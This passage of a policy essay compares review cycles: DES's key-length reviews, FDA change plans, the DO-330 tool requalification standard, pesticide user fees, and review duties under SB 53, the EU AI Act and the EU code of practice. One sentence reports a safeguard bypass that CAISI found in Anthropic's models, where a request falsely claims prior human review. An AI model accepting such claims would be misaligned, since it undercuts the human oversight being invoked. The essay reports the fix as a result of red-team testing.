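Reviews can also fail for reasons other than a lack of capacity. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was the US government's approved method for encrypting unclassified data from 1977, and banks used it widely. The government planned to review it every five years and reaffirmed it in 1983, 1988 and 1993.

DES had a 56-bit key, which gives 2<sup>56</sup>, or about 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup>, possible keys. An attacker with a fast enough machine could try them all. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could do this in about a day. In 1993 Michael Wiener published a design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in three and a half hours on average. NIST reaffirmed DES a few months later, though it said it would consider stronger alternatives at the next review.

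In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built such a machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. It could test about 90 billion keys a second, so trying every key would have taken about nine days:

7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup>/(9 × 10<sup>10</sup>) = 800,000 seconds

The reviewers had good evidence that the DES algorithm itself was sound. Nobody had found an attack much better than trying keys, but computers eventually became cheap enough to make that practical. Replacing DES would also have cost banks a lot of money, and its successor didn't exist yet. NIST started a competition for a new standard in 1997 and adopted the winner in 2001, but didn't withdraw DES until 2005.

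A trigger could have worked better than another date. The government could have decided in 1977 to begin work on a replacement as soon as a machine able to search all the keys in a week could be built for less than, say, $10 million. Anyone could then have used chip prices to check whether the condition was met. Without such a condition, reviewers had to judge whether DES still seemed good enough, and keeping it was always the easier choice.

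### Fewer full reviews

Regulators can save capacity by agreeing to future changes in advance. The FDA can approve a change plan along with a medical device that uses AI, so the company doesn't have to apply again for each update. The plan sets out which changes the company expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. For example, a program that looks for strokes in brain scans could learn from new scans as long as it still found an agreed share of strokes in a fixed test. The company would have to go back to the FDA if a change fell outside the plan or a result fell below the agreed level.

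Change plans suit products with one job and a clear measure of success. A developer could use one for routine updates to a general-purpose model, but the plan couldn't list every ability the next version might gain.

Aviation has a more general way to decide which changes matter. A standard called DO-330 covers software tools that engineers use to develop and check aircraft software. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, sets out its three cases:

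- If the tool, its requirements and its surroundings are all the same as before, nobody has to qualify it again.
- If only the surroundings have changed, the applicant must show that the new ones are equivalent.
- If the tool has changed, the applicant analyses the effects and requalifies whatever they touch.

Even a tiny edit to a tool can require new tests if it affects what engineers rely on the tool to do, while a large edit may not. The applicant bears the burden of proof, so the old qualification doesn't carry over by default.

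This could save an AI regulator a lot of work. Of the 90 new versions a year, suppose 60 needed only an analysis that took a tenth as long as a full review. The total would fall to the equivalent of 36 full reviews:

30 + 60 × 0.1 = 36

The risk is that the analysis is wrong, which is more likely for a retrained model than for patched software. Zietsman recommends the aviation approach for the documents that govern an AI system, such as its standing instructions, but accepts that it fails for the system itself. For models, the approach should work best when the developer changes the tools or setting but not the weights.

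A regulator can also rank its queue by risk. With 1,000 entries and 40 reviews a year, it could spend 30 reviews on the 100 riskiest entries and reach each of them about every three years. The remaining ten reviews would cover the other 900 entries about once every 90 years. That is fine if the ranking is right, so the regulator should pick those ten at random to test the ranking. The test would be slow, because even after three years without finding a problem, the regulator could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in ten of the low-risk entries were bad.

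User fees can increase capacity instead of rationing it, as they probably did for sunscreens, but their design determines which work gets done. EPA charges pesticide companies a service fee for each application, with a deadline for the decision. A separate annual fee helps pay for reviews of older products. A company waiting to sell something new will complain if its application is late, while a company whose old product is awaiting review has little reason to. Even with fees and deadlines, 63% of applications were late, by an average of 171 days, according to Messina's (2025) slides on EPA's pesticide work.

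Fee powers can also expire. EPA's authority to charge fees under TSCA runs only until 11 December 2026, and Congress has put off a longer renewal (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). The short extension sits among provisions on grain standards and passport fees in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). If the authority lapses, EPA will still have to do the evaluations, but with less money. For AI, a fee for each significant version would at least make the budget grow with the workload, but only permanent authority to charge it would protect that budget from legislative disputes.

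### Does a finding change the rule?

AI laws already contain several review duties, and they differ most in what happens after the review.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. These definitions contain the compute and revenue thresholds, so the annual review covers the parts most likely to go stale. But the department can only report to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to change the definitions.

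The 2024 text of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. The Commission can amend the high-risk list itself by delegated act, so it can act on a review fairly quickly, but a new ban would need legislation. The Commission must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that, and propose amendments if necessary. Four years is a long time in AI, and the compute threshold has no review date, although the Commission can change it directly.

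The EU's code of practice puts most of the routine work on developers. Companies that sign it must assess their own safety frameworks at least once a year. For their most capable models, they generally have to send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, and sooner if something undermines their earlier conclusions. These updates change the company's own documents, not the code. The AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage revisions of the code "as appropriate" but sets no date.

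| Review | How often | What a finding does |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 definitions | Yearly | Produces a recommendation, and the legislature decides |
| AI Act list of high-risk uses | Yearly | Can lead to a delegated act |
| AI Act list of banned practices | Yearly | Produces a report, and a change needs legislation |
| AI Act as a whole | Every four years from 2029 | Produces a report and perhaps a proposal |
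| Frameworks under the EU code | At least yearly | Changes the company's framework |
| The EU code itself | No fixed date in the Act | May lead to a revised code |

A finding about a particular model can have a more direct effect. Martino Lena explains that the AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Voluntary tests can also lead to fixes. SecureWorld reports that Anthropic fixed weaknesses in its safeguards after CAISI showed how to get around them, for instance by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request. But correcting one model doesn't update the rule that applies to later models.

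None of these laws specifies how much evidence would require a change. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, found the same gap in four earlier frameworks, including the AI Act. They note, for example, that nobody knows what information would make the EU add a use to its high-risk list or remove one. They don't necessarily consider this a defect, since rules that try to anticipate every case also have limits. That is a fair point about unfamiliar dangers, but for a number such as a compute threshold, the DES case suggests that an agreed condition for changing it is much better than a general duty to review it.

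### The cost of constant revision

Businesses object that they can't plan around rules that keep changing. A developer may spend months preparing a training run, and a hospital may spend as long checking a model before using it. If the rules change halfway through, some of that work is wasted. Large companies can pay lawyers to follow every revision, while small ones may give up. A regulator that revises its rules every year may also never learn whether the last version worked.

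Most of these costs arise when companies don't expect a change. A regulator can reduce them by announcing review dates years ahead, publishing the conditions for a change and giving companies time to adapt. It could also let companies finish training runs already under way under the old threshold, unless tests reveal a serious danger. SB 53 takes this concern into account by requiring the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can determine before training if the law will apply to them.

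Leaving a rule alone doesn't make it predictable either. EPA promised pesticide users predictability when it missed its 2022 deadline and again when it published a new schedule, yet farmers still don't know when it will decide on glyphosate. EU lawmakers postponed most of the high-risk AI rules only weeks before they were due to apply, so companies that had prepared on time gained nothing by doing so.

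Predictability has to give way in an emergency. If a model turns out to help amateurs make biological weapons, a regulator can't wait for the next scheduled review. Companies can still know in advance what counts as an emergency and who decides.
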